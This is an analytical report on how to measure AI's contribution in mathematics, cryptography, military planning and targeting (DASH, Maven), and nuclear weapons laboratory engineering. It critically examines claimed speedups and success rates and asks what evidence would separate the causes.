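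In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. For some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points in the plane with more than n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Erdős's guess was therefore too low, but the proof does not give the exact maximum, so his original question remains open.

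### How many attempts failed

A count of solved problems does not give a success rate, because it leaves out failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". When OpenAI published ten results in August, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

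OpenAI's next release did include the number of problems attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October an unreleased OpenAI model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced 372 results. OpenAI described 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. Experts would probably have solved close to none of the problems with the same effort, so 6% is remarkable, but the model is far from able to solve whatever it tries.

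Counting failed attempts also raises the estimated cost of each solution. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost the same, OpenAI spent about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution, still far below the million dollars that Generous and colleagues assumed a team of specialists would need for one promising idea.

Adamczewski and Bloom chose in advance 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, selecting them for interest and difficulty. They gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

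This result is compatible with djbinder's count. By August, people had been using AI on Erdős's problems for months and had already solved the easier ones. The models also had to write their answers as computer-checkable proofs within a small budget. The count better reflects what the whole field achieved with many attempts and the best models, but someone making a single attempt at a hard problem could expect results closer to the test's.

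### Who solved them

OpenAI says almost every one of the 372 results came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). If so, people gave little help during the attempts. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check this claim for the others.

However, people had already done a lot of the work. Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. The model also drew on human methods. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Proofs and Prompts' collection of mathematicians' responses, Roman Sauer called OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems deeply creative and recognised one of his own favourite techniques in both. Any mathematician who had read Sauer's papers could have used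 the technique, so the model's contribution was finding new uses for it.

Other results came from people and AI working closely together. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with internal Claude models. The Clay Institute offers a prize for that problem too. According to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, the institute's president told the BBC that the rules predate AI and that the institute has not decided who would get the money. In September, Epoch AI changed the policy on human-AI collaborations for *Open Problems*, its set of unsolved problems for testing models.

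The Navier–Stokes proof led to the most serious dispute over credit. Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the proof's method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, argues that the human research behind the proof makes it hard to say what counts as an AI discovery.

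Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about whether people or the agents found the promising approach, which affects the measurement of uplift as well as the credit. If Buckmaster is right that people found it, the 88 hours leave out the time they spent on what may have been the hardest part.

Such disputes could also make future counts harder to interpret. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison quotes, warns that a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. Tao also compares good open problems to a resource that people are mining faster than it can be renewed. The rate of solutions could therefore fall in a few years, even if AI keeps improving, because the well-known problems have run out.

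### Solving problems and understanding them

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

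The number of famous problems solved used to be a good proxy for mathematical progress because people could rarely solve one without developing new ideas, and they had to understand those ideas to write the proof. An AI system can produce a correct proof that no human has understood. Such a proof adds to the count, but mathematicians may not be able to do anything they couldn't do before.

A count also omits work that makes later theorems easy. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes one of his best theorems as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminary definitions are right. Most of the value was in the definitions, which would not appear on any list of solved problems. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Tao said at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that mathematicians must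 also check proofs, explain them clearly and make sure that others understand them.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. He expects that mathematicians would find some uses if they understood the ideas in all 372 papers, and he sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central. He adds that the alternative is to let AI understand and apply the ideas too.

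The medallists' argument about the purpose of mathematics is convincing. It applies less to a government assessing whether a rival has gained an advantage, because a state can use a correct result that its experts only partly understand.

### Why proofs are easier to check than experiments

A proof assistant such as Lean lets a computer check a proof. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a small, trusted program confirms that each step follows from the previous ones by the rules of logic. Anyone can rerun the program and get the same answer, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

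Experimental science has nothing like this. To test a claim about a new drug or material, a laboratory needs equipment, samples, skilled staff and often months of work. If it fails to reproduce the result, the claim may be false or the laboratory may have made a mistake. This is one reason mathematics has produced such clear evidence of AI's abilities, while the eight-week laboratory trial described earlier left a wide range of possible effects.

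Even in mathematics, people still do much of the checking. Only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. For another test, First Proof, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to just ten problems. Four AI systems combined earned passing grades on seven of the ten problems, according to *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, by the Washington Post's Carolyn Johnson. No single system necessarily solved all seven.

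A computer-checked proof can prove the wrong statement. In Lean, for example, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if the numbers are defined as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). An author who forgets this could write a statement that looks like a famous problem but is much easier to prove. When Leech and colleagues wrote in October, nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. An expert has to read the statements to confirm this, but that takes far less time than checking a long proof.

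### From theorems to security

Advances in mathematics can affect cryptography quickly, whereas most mathematical results take years to affect anything outside mathematics, if they ever do. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that experts believe are hard, though nobody has proved it. RSA, a widely used method, depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. If someone finds a faster way to do such a calculation, every system that depends on it becomes weaker, even if its software contains no mistakes.

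How much a faster attack weakens a cipher depends on the size of the improvement. Suppose that breaking a key takes 2^128 steps and someone finds a method a thousand times faster. The attack would still take about 2^118 steps, and a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about ten billion years. Cryptographers would rightly call this a weakness, but it would not put anyone's messages at risk.

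Anthropic published its first findings on 28 July 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Post-quantum schemes run on ordinary computers but should also resist attacks by quantum computers. Neither finding affected any system in use. Willison reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens for this research.

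In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, Green (2026) explains why the two findings needed different kinds of checking. The researchers could demonstrate the attack by running it on a weaker version of HAWK, which takes a few hours. The AES result was a subtle speedup, and confirming it requires a proof and experts who can tell whether the proof addresses the right question.

Anthropic published more research around the end of November, this time on lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points on which several post-quantum schemes rely. DiMolfetta and Dille (2026) report in *Post-post-quantum encryption?* that these findings were theoretical and did not threaten current systems.

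### The findings that stayed secret

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of America's most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces part of the notice, in which the agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, then urged all organisations to do the same as soon as possible.

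Britain's NCSC confirmed the next day that a previously undisclosed discovery existed, but saw no immediate threat. The agency, which American officials had briefed, said the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December. In the version Anthropic published, the companies said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the US government. They also said that the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. Many people could have assumed a connection, because the NSA's notice came out only a day or two after the news about those papers.

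| Finding | What it concerns | Stated effect | Technical details |
|---|---|---|---|
| July research | HAWK and a simplified version of AES | No effect on systems in use | Published |
| Lattice papers | Mathematics behind some post-quantum schemes | No threat to current systems | Published |
| Findings announced in December | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet | No immediate threat to the public | Withheld |

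The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact discovery dates. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a version of RSA that protects online finance. However, an algorithm can be weaker than previously thought without being broken.

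### What outsiders can infer

When a finding is secret, outsiders can estimate how likely each official reaction would be if the finding were serious and if it were minor. The NSA's notice is only moderate evidence that the finding is serious, because the agency already wanted operators to change their cryptography. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports 1 January as one of the agency's deadlines. For example, someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the finding was serious, and judged such a notice three times as likely if it was serious as if it was minor, should raise their estimate to 25%.

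The companies' actions are stronger evidence than anyone's statements. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems in several years' time, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. A rushed switch is expensive and can cause failures, so they would be unlikely to make one just to advertise their models. Britain's confirmation is also useful because it comes from a second government's experts, although they assessed the same finding rather than making it themselves.

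The official messages seemed to conflict. The NSA wrote of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

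The NSA's phrase referred to both the new discoveries and existing concerns about quantum computers, and its notice was for people who protect information that may need to stay secret for decades. The agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. A message sent today could therefore be exposed in the future by a weakness that nobody can exploit yet.

"No immediate threat" could mean that the new methods are still too slow to use against real systems, or that they work but officials believe nobody hostile has them. In the first case, the danger depends on further mathematical progress, and in the second, on how well the companies keep the methods secret. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Derek Johnson (2026) takes the joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe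 is imminent, which is reasonable in either case.

The recommended move to post-quantum standards suggests that the weaknesses are in the older methods those standards replace, since that is where the move would help most. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that he had been briefed. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another older method, was affected, though he may have been urging caution rather than revealing what he had heard. Bitcoin also relies on elliptic curves. Its price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 around the time of the joint statement and fell back by mid-afternoon, so traders also seem to have found the statement hard to interpret.

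None of these reactions shows how much AI contributed. The companies have not said how much the search cost, how many attempts failed or what their researchers did themselves. They also have not made clear whether they found the same weaknesses. But cryptographers have studied the internet's main cryptographic algorithms for decades, and two companies found new weaknesses within months of each other. That timing would be a surprising coincidence if AI had not played a large part, and it suggests that another developer with similar models could make such discoveries too.

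## Military planning experiments and the Maven targeting system

Nobody can find out whether a battle plan works without using it, so armed forces that want to measure how much AI helps with planning rely on people to judge plans that are never carried out. The US Air Force ran three such experiments in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Military staff worked through simulated combat in Las Vegas, and software companies built AI tools to help them.

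The staff and the tools had to produce courses of action, which are sequences of steps for achieving what a commander wants. For an airstrike, a course of action might set out the bomber's route, the refuelling aircraft and sensors that support the bomber, and a way to suppress air defences. Several routes may work, each with its own risks, and the Air Force hopes software can explore more of them than a person has time for.

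### Ten plans in eight seconds

DASH 2, held in July 2025, covered one part of this work: choosing the best available weapon for a target. Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

Breaking Defense used these figures to calculate that AI was 400 times faster per plan, averaging 0.8 seconds against 320 for humans. A commander who wants a few good options may care more about the time taken to produce the whole set, which was 120 times shorter with AI. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said AI was 16 times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. That would cut 16 minutes to one, and the remaining minute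 might include the time people took to read the recommendations and choose, but Ohlund did not explain his calculation.

Major General Robert Claude, who works on the same programme, told reporters that the AI plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He described the errors as subtle, such as not accounting for the type of sensor needed in particular weather. Such errors are harder to notice than absurd ones, so an expert has to check any plan a commander might use.

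Checking AI plans can use up most of the time AI saves. If an expert needed one minute to check each plan, producing and checking ten AI plans would take just over ten minutes instead of eight seconds. AI would then be only about 1.6 times as fast as the staff, assuming nobody needed to check the staff's plans.

*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's official account by Henley, describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. This is compatible with General Claude's warning, because the staff's plans may have had faults too. But AI produced about 30 times as many options, so at the same error rate it would also have produced about 30 times as many faulty ones. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Ohlund said that one more adjustment to one company's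 software would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, about 90 of every 300 solutions would be faulty.

The tools ranked their recommendations, so nobody would have to read all 300. The most useful measure would therefore be how often the top-ranked plan was sound, but the Air Force reported only overall accuracy.

### 97% against 48%

In September 2025, DASH 3 moved on to full courses of action. Staff from the United States, Canada and Britain tackled problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI tools produced plans in less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

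The speed figures are not quite consistent. Ohlund also said that AI was up to 90% faster, but cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves almost two minutes. By either figure, AI was much faster than people at this task.

The quality figures are harder to interpret. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans itself. The Air Force released only summary results, without its criteria or the number of plans behind each percentage, and did not report whether its judges knew which plans had involved AI. Graders in the trial by Gupta and colleagues described earlier did not know.

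The comparison is also between the best of several AI systems and typical people. If seven equally good systems each produced viable plans 80% of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top system would score about 89% on average through luck alone. Luck cannot explain a gap as wide as the one between 97% and 48%, because a score of 97%, if it is simply the share of plans judged viable, requires at least 29 plans. But the top system would probably do somewhat worse in a second test. Its score still matters because an air force can buy only the best system. But to learn whether that system plans better than people can, the Air Force would have to compare it with the best human team.

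Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken staff outside their normal training. Most knew air operations but also had to plan with ships, satellites and cyber tools. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Participants had an hour, were deliberately put under pressure, and worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data. The 48% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well experienced planners handle familiar problems.

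The scenario was new to both the people and the AI tools, and both received the same briefing of about 20 pages. People forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools retained everything. The comparison is reasonable for a sudden crisis involving several armed services, which could put real staff in much the same position.

However, the winning company had done a lot of work beforehand to clean up the briefing's spreadsheets and rewrite its text so that the software could use them. The reported planning time of under a minute excludes this work, and in a war somebody might have to repeat it whenever new data arrived in a different form. A fairer test would have given the human planners the tidied data too.

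The 97% figure is for the machine's recommendations, but the Air Force had set out to measure something closer to uplift. In its request to companies, reproduced by BidNet Direct, it asked how quickly and accurately a "human-machine team" makes decisions, and how many opportunities to decide the team misses. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the machine's recommendations "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Staff who improved on such plans might do better than either people or AI alone, or their corrections might take up the time AI had saved.

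Where the Air Force does compare people with and without AI, the order of the runs may affect the result. ExecutiveGov describes a DASH experiment in which staff first worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then through a similar one with AI, by which point they had practised. Practice could account for a modest improvement in accuracy, but not for a reduction in time from 16 minutes to eight seconds.

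Even a very large gain at this task might not make planning as a whole much faster. Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute. If all 13 took equally long, doing one instantly would save less than 8% of the time. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Nobody tested the plans against an opponent either. A viable plan is one that a force could carry out, but it might still fail.

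The Air Force continued these experiments in 2026 but published less about the results. After a May experiment, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends showed "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed" and that analysis was continuing. According to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, software in a later experiment recorded how staff performed with and without the companies' tools. The Air Force therefore has the data for a proper comparison, but its announcement gave no figures for speed or viability.

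### From a hundred targets a day to five thousand

The US military already uses another AI system, the Maven Smart System, in war. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video with computer vision. The data company Palantir builds the current system.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a system that puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on a single map and marks possible targets for people to review. A user can then compare the available aircraft or weapons, order a strike and watch its effects on the same screen. Palantir later added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, which let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman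 and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson explains that the language models do not pick out targets in images, but they speed up the steps that lead to a decision.

The best-known figures for Maven's uplift come from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, gives them as follows.

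| Stage | Targets processed per day |
|---|---|
| Before computer vision | Fewer than 100 |
| With computer vision | 1,000 |
| With computer vision and Claude | 5,000 |

Together, the two steps amount to a gain of more than fiftyfold. Other publications, including GZERO Media (2026), repeat some of these numbers but do not independently confirm them. CSIS traces the gains to Manson's book *Project Maven*, which does not name the official. The official's agency also helped run the programme, and it is unclear how much work "processing" a target involves.

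The tenfold gain from computer vision is at least plausible. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering instantly, the gain could be up to 33 times, according to the formula for partial speed-ups given earlier.

But some of that gain would come from putting the data in one place, which does not require AI. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). To find out what computer vision adds, the military would have to give some teams the same map and data with the automatic detections switched off.

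Comparing staff numbers avoids having to define a processed target. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war team of more than 2,000. This suggests that each person accomplished about a hundred times as much. However, the baseline is two decades old, so the figure also includes the effects of all other improvements in sensors, networks and software since then. Exercises are also easier than war, where the enemy is trying to hide.

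None of these figures measures how many of the targets were correct. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong when American special forces first used it in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that this early use reduced civilian harm. The software has improved a great deal since then, so the error rate in Somalia is a poor guide to its current error rate.

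Higher volume can still cause more mistakes, even if accuracy improves. At a 2% error rate, 100 targets a day would produce two mistakes, and 5,000 would produce 100. To keep mistakes at two a day, the error rate would have to fall to 0.04%. People may also check less carefully as the pace rises. One officer described rapidly approving the software's detections: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

### More strikes in Iran, but no victory

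The United States went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. It struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said AI was speeding up work that used to take hours or days.

Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is an average of about 340 a day, or 7% of the 5,000 a day that Maven could reportedly process. Even the first day's total was close to the 1,000 that the official said Maven could handle before Claude. The comparison is rough, because commanders may have rejected many of the targets that Maven processed. But it suggests that for most of the campaign something other than Maven's capacity limited the number of strikes, such as the supply of aircraft, weapons or worthwhile targets. The increase from 1,000 to 5,000 may therefore have added few strikes, though it could have saved staff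 time or given commanders a better choice of targets.

Manson also cautions, in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". The United States chose when to begin its attack, so planners could have prepared a long list of targets beforehand by slower methods.

Steckler accepts that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes, but argues that this neither brought strategic success nor fundamentally changed how America fights. He compares the war to Vietnam, where the United States flew hundreds of thousands of attack sorties and still lost. Events since he published in August have supported him. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by late November, nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers were risking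 the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at Carnegie, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

This is a strong argument against measuring success by the number of targets. Maven may still have made a difference, but nobody knows how the war would have gone without it. Iran might have kept more of its forces and done more damage. The promise of very fast strikes may also have led American leaders to expect a short war, in which case AI may have left them worse off.

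Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely performed as programmed. A defender of Maven could argue that it did what commanders asked of it and was never meant to decide what the strikes should achieve. But this defence implies that better targeting is worth little when the strategy is wrong.

The defender could also point to wars in which destroying targets quickly contributes more directly to the war's aim. Iran's government could lose thousands of buildings and launchers and still refuse to give in, but an army that loses its vehicles cannot keep advancing. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, an American team used Maven to find Russian forces and passed their locations to the Ukrainians, as many as 267 in one day. The American commander in the Pacific has spoken of using drones and other systems to hold off a Chinese invasion of Taiwan for a month, until more American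 forces arrive. Each ship sunk would reduce the force that could land.

These examples are better evidence of Maven's value than the Iran example is, although the plan for Taiwan remains untested. In Ukraine, the benefit also depended on the supply of weapons, because finding more targets achieves little without enough weapons to strike them. Kraus notes that Ukraine could more easily strike the targets Maven had found once the United States supplied rocket launchers with guided missiles.

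### What military benchmarks lack

Better tests before a war would help commanders judge AI systems. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* reports that the number of benchmark studies involving large language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but that only about 2% concerned defence. Most of the defence studies dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity, leaving out much of what military staff do.

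CSIS argues that defence also lacks a unit for measuring AI's value. A company can put a price on each programming problem that a model solves, but a military course of action has no price, and a good one balances the mission against the risk to the force. The think tank proposes measuring decision time saved, errors avoided and mission reliability under uncertainty. It wants the Pentagon to run uplift studies in simulations that include disrupted conditions and several actors. It also calls for shared scoring rules and a common store of benchmarks.

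The DASH experiments already have some of these features, but their results are hard to combine without shared scoring. One company's 70% in DASH 2 was for matching weapons to targets, while another's 97% in DASH 3 was for complete courses of action, so comparing the two figures cannot show whether the tools improved.

The Federation of American Scientists memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* focuses on how the Pentagon buys AI. It finds that the department has no standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. It recommends that the Pentagon test products before awarding contracts and run its own attacks on them instead of relying on the sellers. It also recommends that tests reflect the region and mission in which troops will use a system, and continue after deployment because a model's performance can decline as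 conditions change.

The memo also recommends testing people and AI together. In a Pentagon programme on AI for air combat, expert test pilots often overrode the system too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Testing the AI alone would have overstated what pilot and machine could achieve together. People can also trust a system too much, as the officer who accepted one detection after another did, and testing the software alone would miss that too.

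Most of these proposals would still measure output, such as faster decisions with fewer errors. War games could come closer to measuring outcomes. The military could randomly give some teams AI, have all teams play the same scenario against human opponents, and count how often each group achieved its aim. The results would depend on the game's assumptions about how an enemy behaves under attack, including when it would give up, which the planners of the Iran campaign seem to have misjudged.

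## AI in weapons laboratories: the Aires Tide test vehicle

Engineers, unlike military planners, can build what they design and see whether it works. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and maintains America's nuclear weapons, announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle its laboratories had developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. The vehicle carries sensors to measure the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target, but is not itself a weapon. According to NNSA (2026), developing it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than it would have been with "traditional manufacturing".

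The agency's head, Brandon Williams, made the official case in September in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026). He argues that the United States needs to field new nuclear weapons quickly when threats change, yet warheads take years to develop. He doesn't expect any single technology to solve this problem, but thinks AI combined with 3D printing could bring a solution much closer. He considers the method the laboratories used to design and make the vehicle more important than the vehicle itself.

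### The claimed savings

Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* reports that researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles between October 2025 and March 2026. Sandia, one of three American nuclear weapons laboratories, says this would normally take about two years. This estimate is the closest thing to a baseline, as neither NNSA nor its laboratories have named a particular conventional programme for comparison.

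Five months instead of 24 is about 4.8 times faster, not seven. For a sevenfold gain, the conventional programme would have to take almost three years. NNSA may have used a different baseline or counted only part of the work. The first outdoor flight Sandia reports was on 19 May, about seven and a half months after work began. If the usual two years would have included such a flight, the gain was only about threefold.

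The laboratories displayed an 11-foot version of the vehicle in Washington, but the two they flight-tested in Utah were smaller. They dropped both from a balloon at about 32,000 feet, roughly airliner cruising altitude. SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* reports that the team recovered one of the two. NNSA called both flights successful. The flights show that the method can produce a vehicle that flies and collects data, but a balloon drop is a much gentler test than a flight on a missile.

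The cost claim is even harder to check, because NNSA gave a ratio without dollar figures. It did not say whether the cost included staff, failed designs or time on El Capitan and Venado, two of its largest supercomputers. The agency planned to spend $600 million on AI in 2026, and including even a small share of that could change the ratio a lot. Because NNSA already owns the computers, leaving them out makes sense for estimating the cost of one more vehicle, but a country without such machines would have very different costs.

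A fifteenfold saving would be valuable even if the cheap vehicles were less reliable. If half of them failed, the laboratories would still get seven or eight useful flights for the price of one conventional flight. The best measure would therefore be the cost per useful flight, which also depends on whether the cheap vehicles collect equally good data.

### What AI did and what printing did

AI helped mainly with design. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, told SIGNAL Media that his team had connected AI to its simulation software. An engineer could describe what a part had to do, and the AI would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. Turner suggested that engineers would otherwise spend 99% of their time setting up this work. He was probably speaking loosely, but having AI do even half of an engineer's routine work would save a lot of time.

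SIGNAL Media identifies the model as "OpenAI Version 3", which probably means o3, one of the 2025 models in RAND's hacking trial. A newer model might save more time.

The team printed the vehicle's body in less than a week. Sandia says printing the pieces together, instead of one at a time, significantly reduced time and cost. Turner, the project leader, said standard manufacturing would have taken "forever", so by this account much of the saving came from the printer.

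The credit is hard to divide, as a hypothetical programme illustrates. In this programme, AI speeds up only the design, printing only the manufacturing, and new management only the reviews.

| Invented programme | Conventional | New |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 8 months | 2 months |
| Manufacturing | 10 months | 1 month |
| Reviews and waiting | 6 months | 2 months |
| Total | 24 months | 5 months |

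AI accounts for six of the 19 months saved, or about a third. If the laboratory had adopted AI and changed nothing else, the programme would have taken 18 months and been 1.3 times faster. If it had already adopted printing and the new management, AI would have cut the remaining 11 months to five, a 2.2-fold speedup. Both figures are correct, and both are well below the 4.8-fold speedup that a press release could attribute to "AI and additive manufacturing".

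The stages also affect one another. AI may propose shapes that only a printer can make, in which case neither technology would achieve much alone. Some of the saving would then come from using them together, and any method of dividing it between them would require an arbitrary choice.

### Urgency and risk

NNSA was also changing its management. In January 2026, while the team was working on Aires Tide, Williams was calling for a "culture of urgency" at the agency (Salem, 2026, *NNSA shifting to a “culture of urgency” and “production mindset”*).

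Such changes can save a lot of time by themselves. In *Remarks at SW21*, a speech given in May, Williams (2026) said that NNSA had completed the first production unit of the B61-13 bomb almost a year ahead of schedule. He credited managers who had told staff to accept more risk, and staff who had responded with "focus, ingenuity, and urgency". A component of another warhead was 18 months early, which he took as a further sign of urgency. Later in the speech, he presented AI as a way to reach future goals.

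The laboratories were working on faster and cheaper flight tests before Aires Tide. Kansas City National Security Campus' *KCNSC manufactures critical payload vehicle for test rocket* describes a June 2025 flight under a Los Alamos programme called the Responsive Development Experiment. Sandia National Laboratories' *Developing new and improved safety technology for nuclear weapons* links SkyFox, Sandia's low-cost test platform, to 3D printing, off-the-shelf electronics and reusable vehicles. If these programmes had already shortened the usual schedule, two years may be an outdated baseline for Aires Tide.

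Accepting risk can make a programme look faster than it is. Suppose a laboratory skips six months of checks, and one project in ten then fails and needs an extra year of work. The average project still finishes 4.8 months sooner, so skipping the checks may be a good decision. But if the laboratory announces only its successes, the public will see a saving of six months.

Taking risks may have been especially easy on Aires Tide. Sandia says it built the vehicle to demonstrate a concept, not for production, so the team may have been able to skip checks that a regular test vehicle would need. The project was also the flagship demonstration of a presidential initiative and had access to some of the world's fastest computers. An ordinary project might not get the same attention.

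### Figures that would separate the causes

To estimate AI's share, an outsider would need:

- the hours engineers spent on design, and the hours they needed for similar parts without AI
- the time and cost of making the same design by conventional methods
- the time spent on reviews and waiting, and a list of any checks the team skipped
- the cost and duration of comparable earlier vehicles, including unsuccessful ones
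- the cost of computing, AI licences and discarded designs

The NNSA and Sandia announcements give only the length of the whole project, a rough time for conventional methods, the printing time and the overall cost ratio. Turner told SIGNAL Media that Sandia has the data to compare time and cost, but he gave no figures.

Sandia could also run a small experiment with 40 parts for future test vehicles, randomly assigning half to engineers with AI and half to engineers without it, then printing all of them. Since both groups would use the same printers and follow the same rules about risk, any large difference in design time would probably be due to AI. METR ran its first trial of programmers in a similar way.

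Williams' larger claim, that the method could speed up weapons development, also depends on how much of a weapons programme it affects. He complained in May that the B61-12 bomb took from 2008 to 2021 to reach its first production unit. If developing a test vehicle had taken two of those 13 years, doing it in five months instead would have shortened the programme by about 12%, or by less if other work was going on at the same time. NNSA wants to cut the time for fielding new weapons from ten years or more to five, so it would have to speed up many other parts of the work besides flight tests, including the production of nuclear materials.

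### Doubling the productivity of research

NNSA calls Aires Tide the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump launched on 24 November 2025 to speed up research with AI. Work on Aires Tide had started the month before, so the mission is not responsible for all of it. The Department of Energy, which includes NNSA, leads the mission and plans to connect AI with the supercomputers, facilities and scientific data at its 17 national laboratories.

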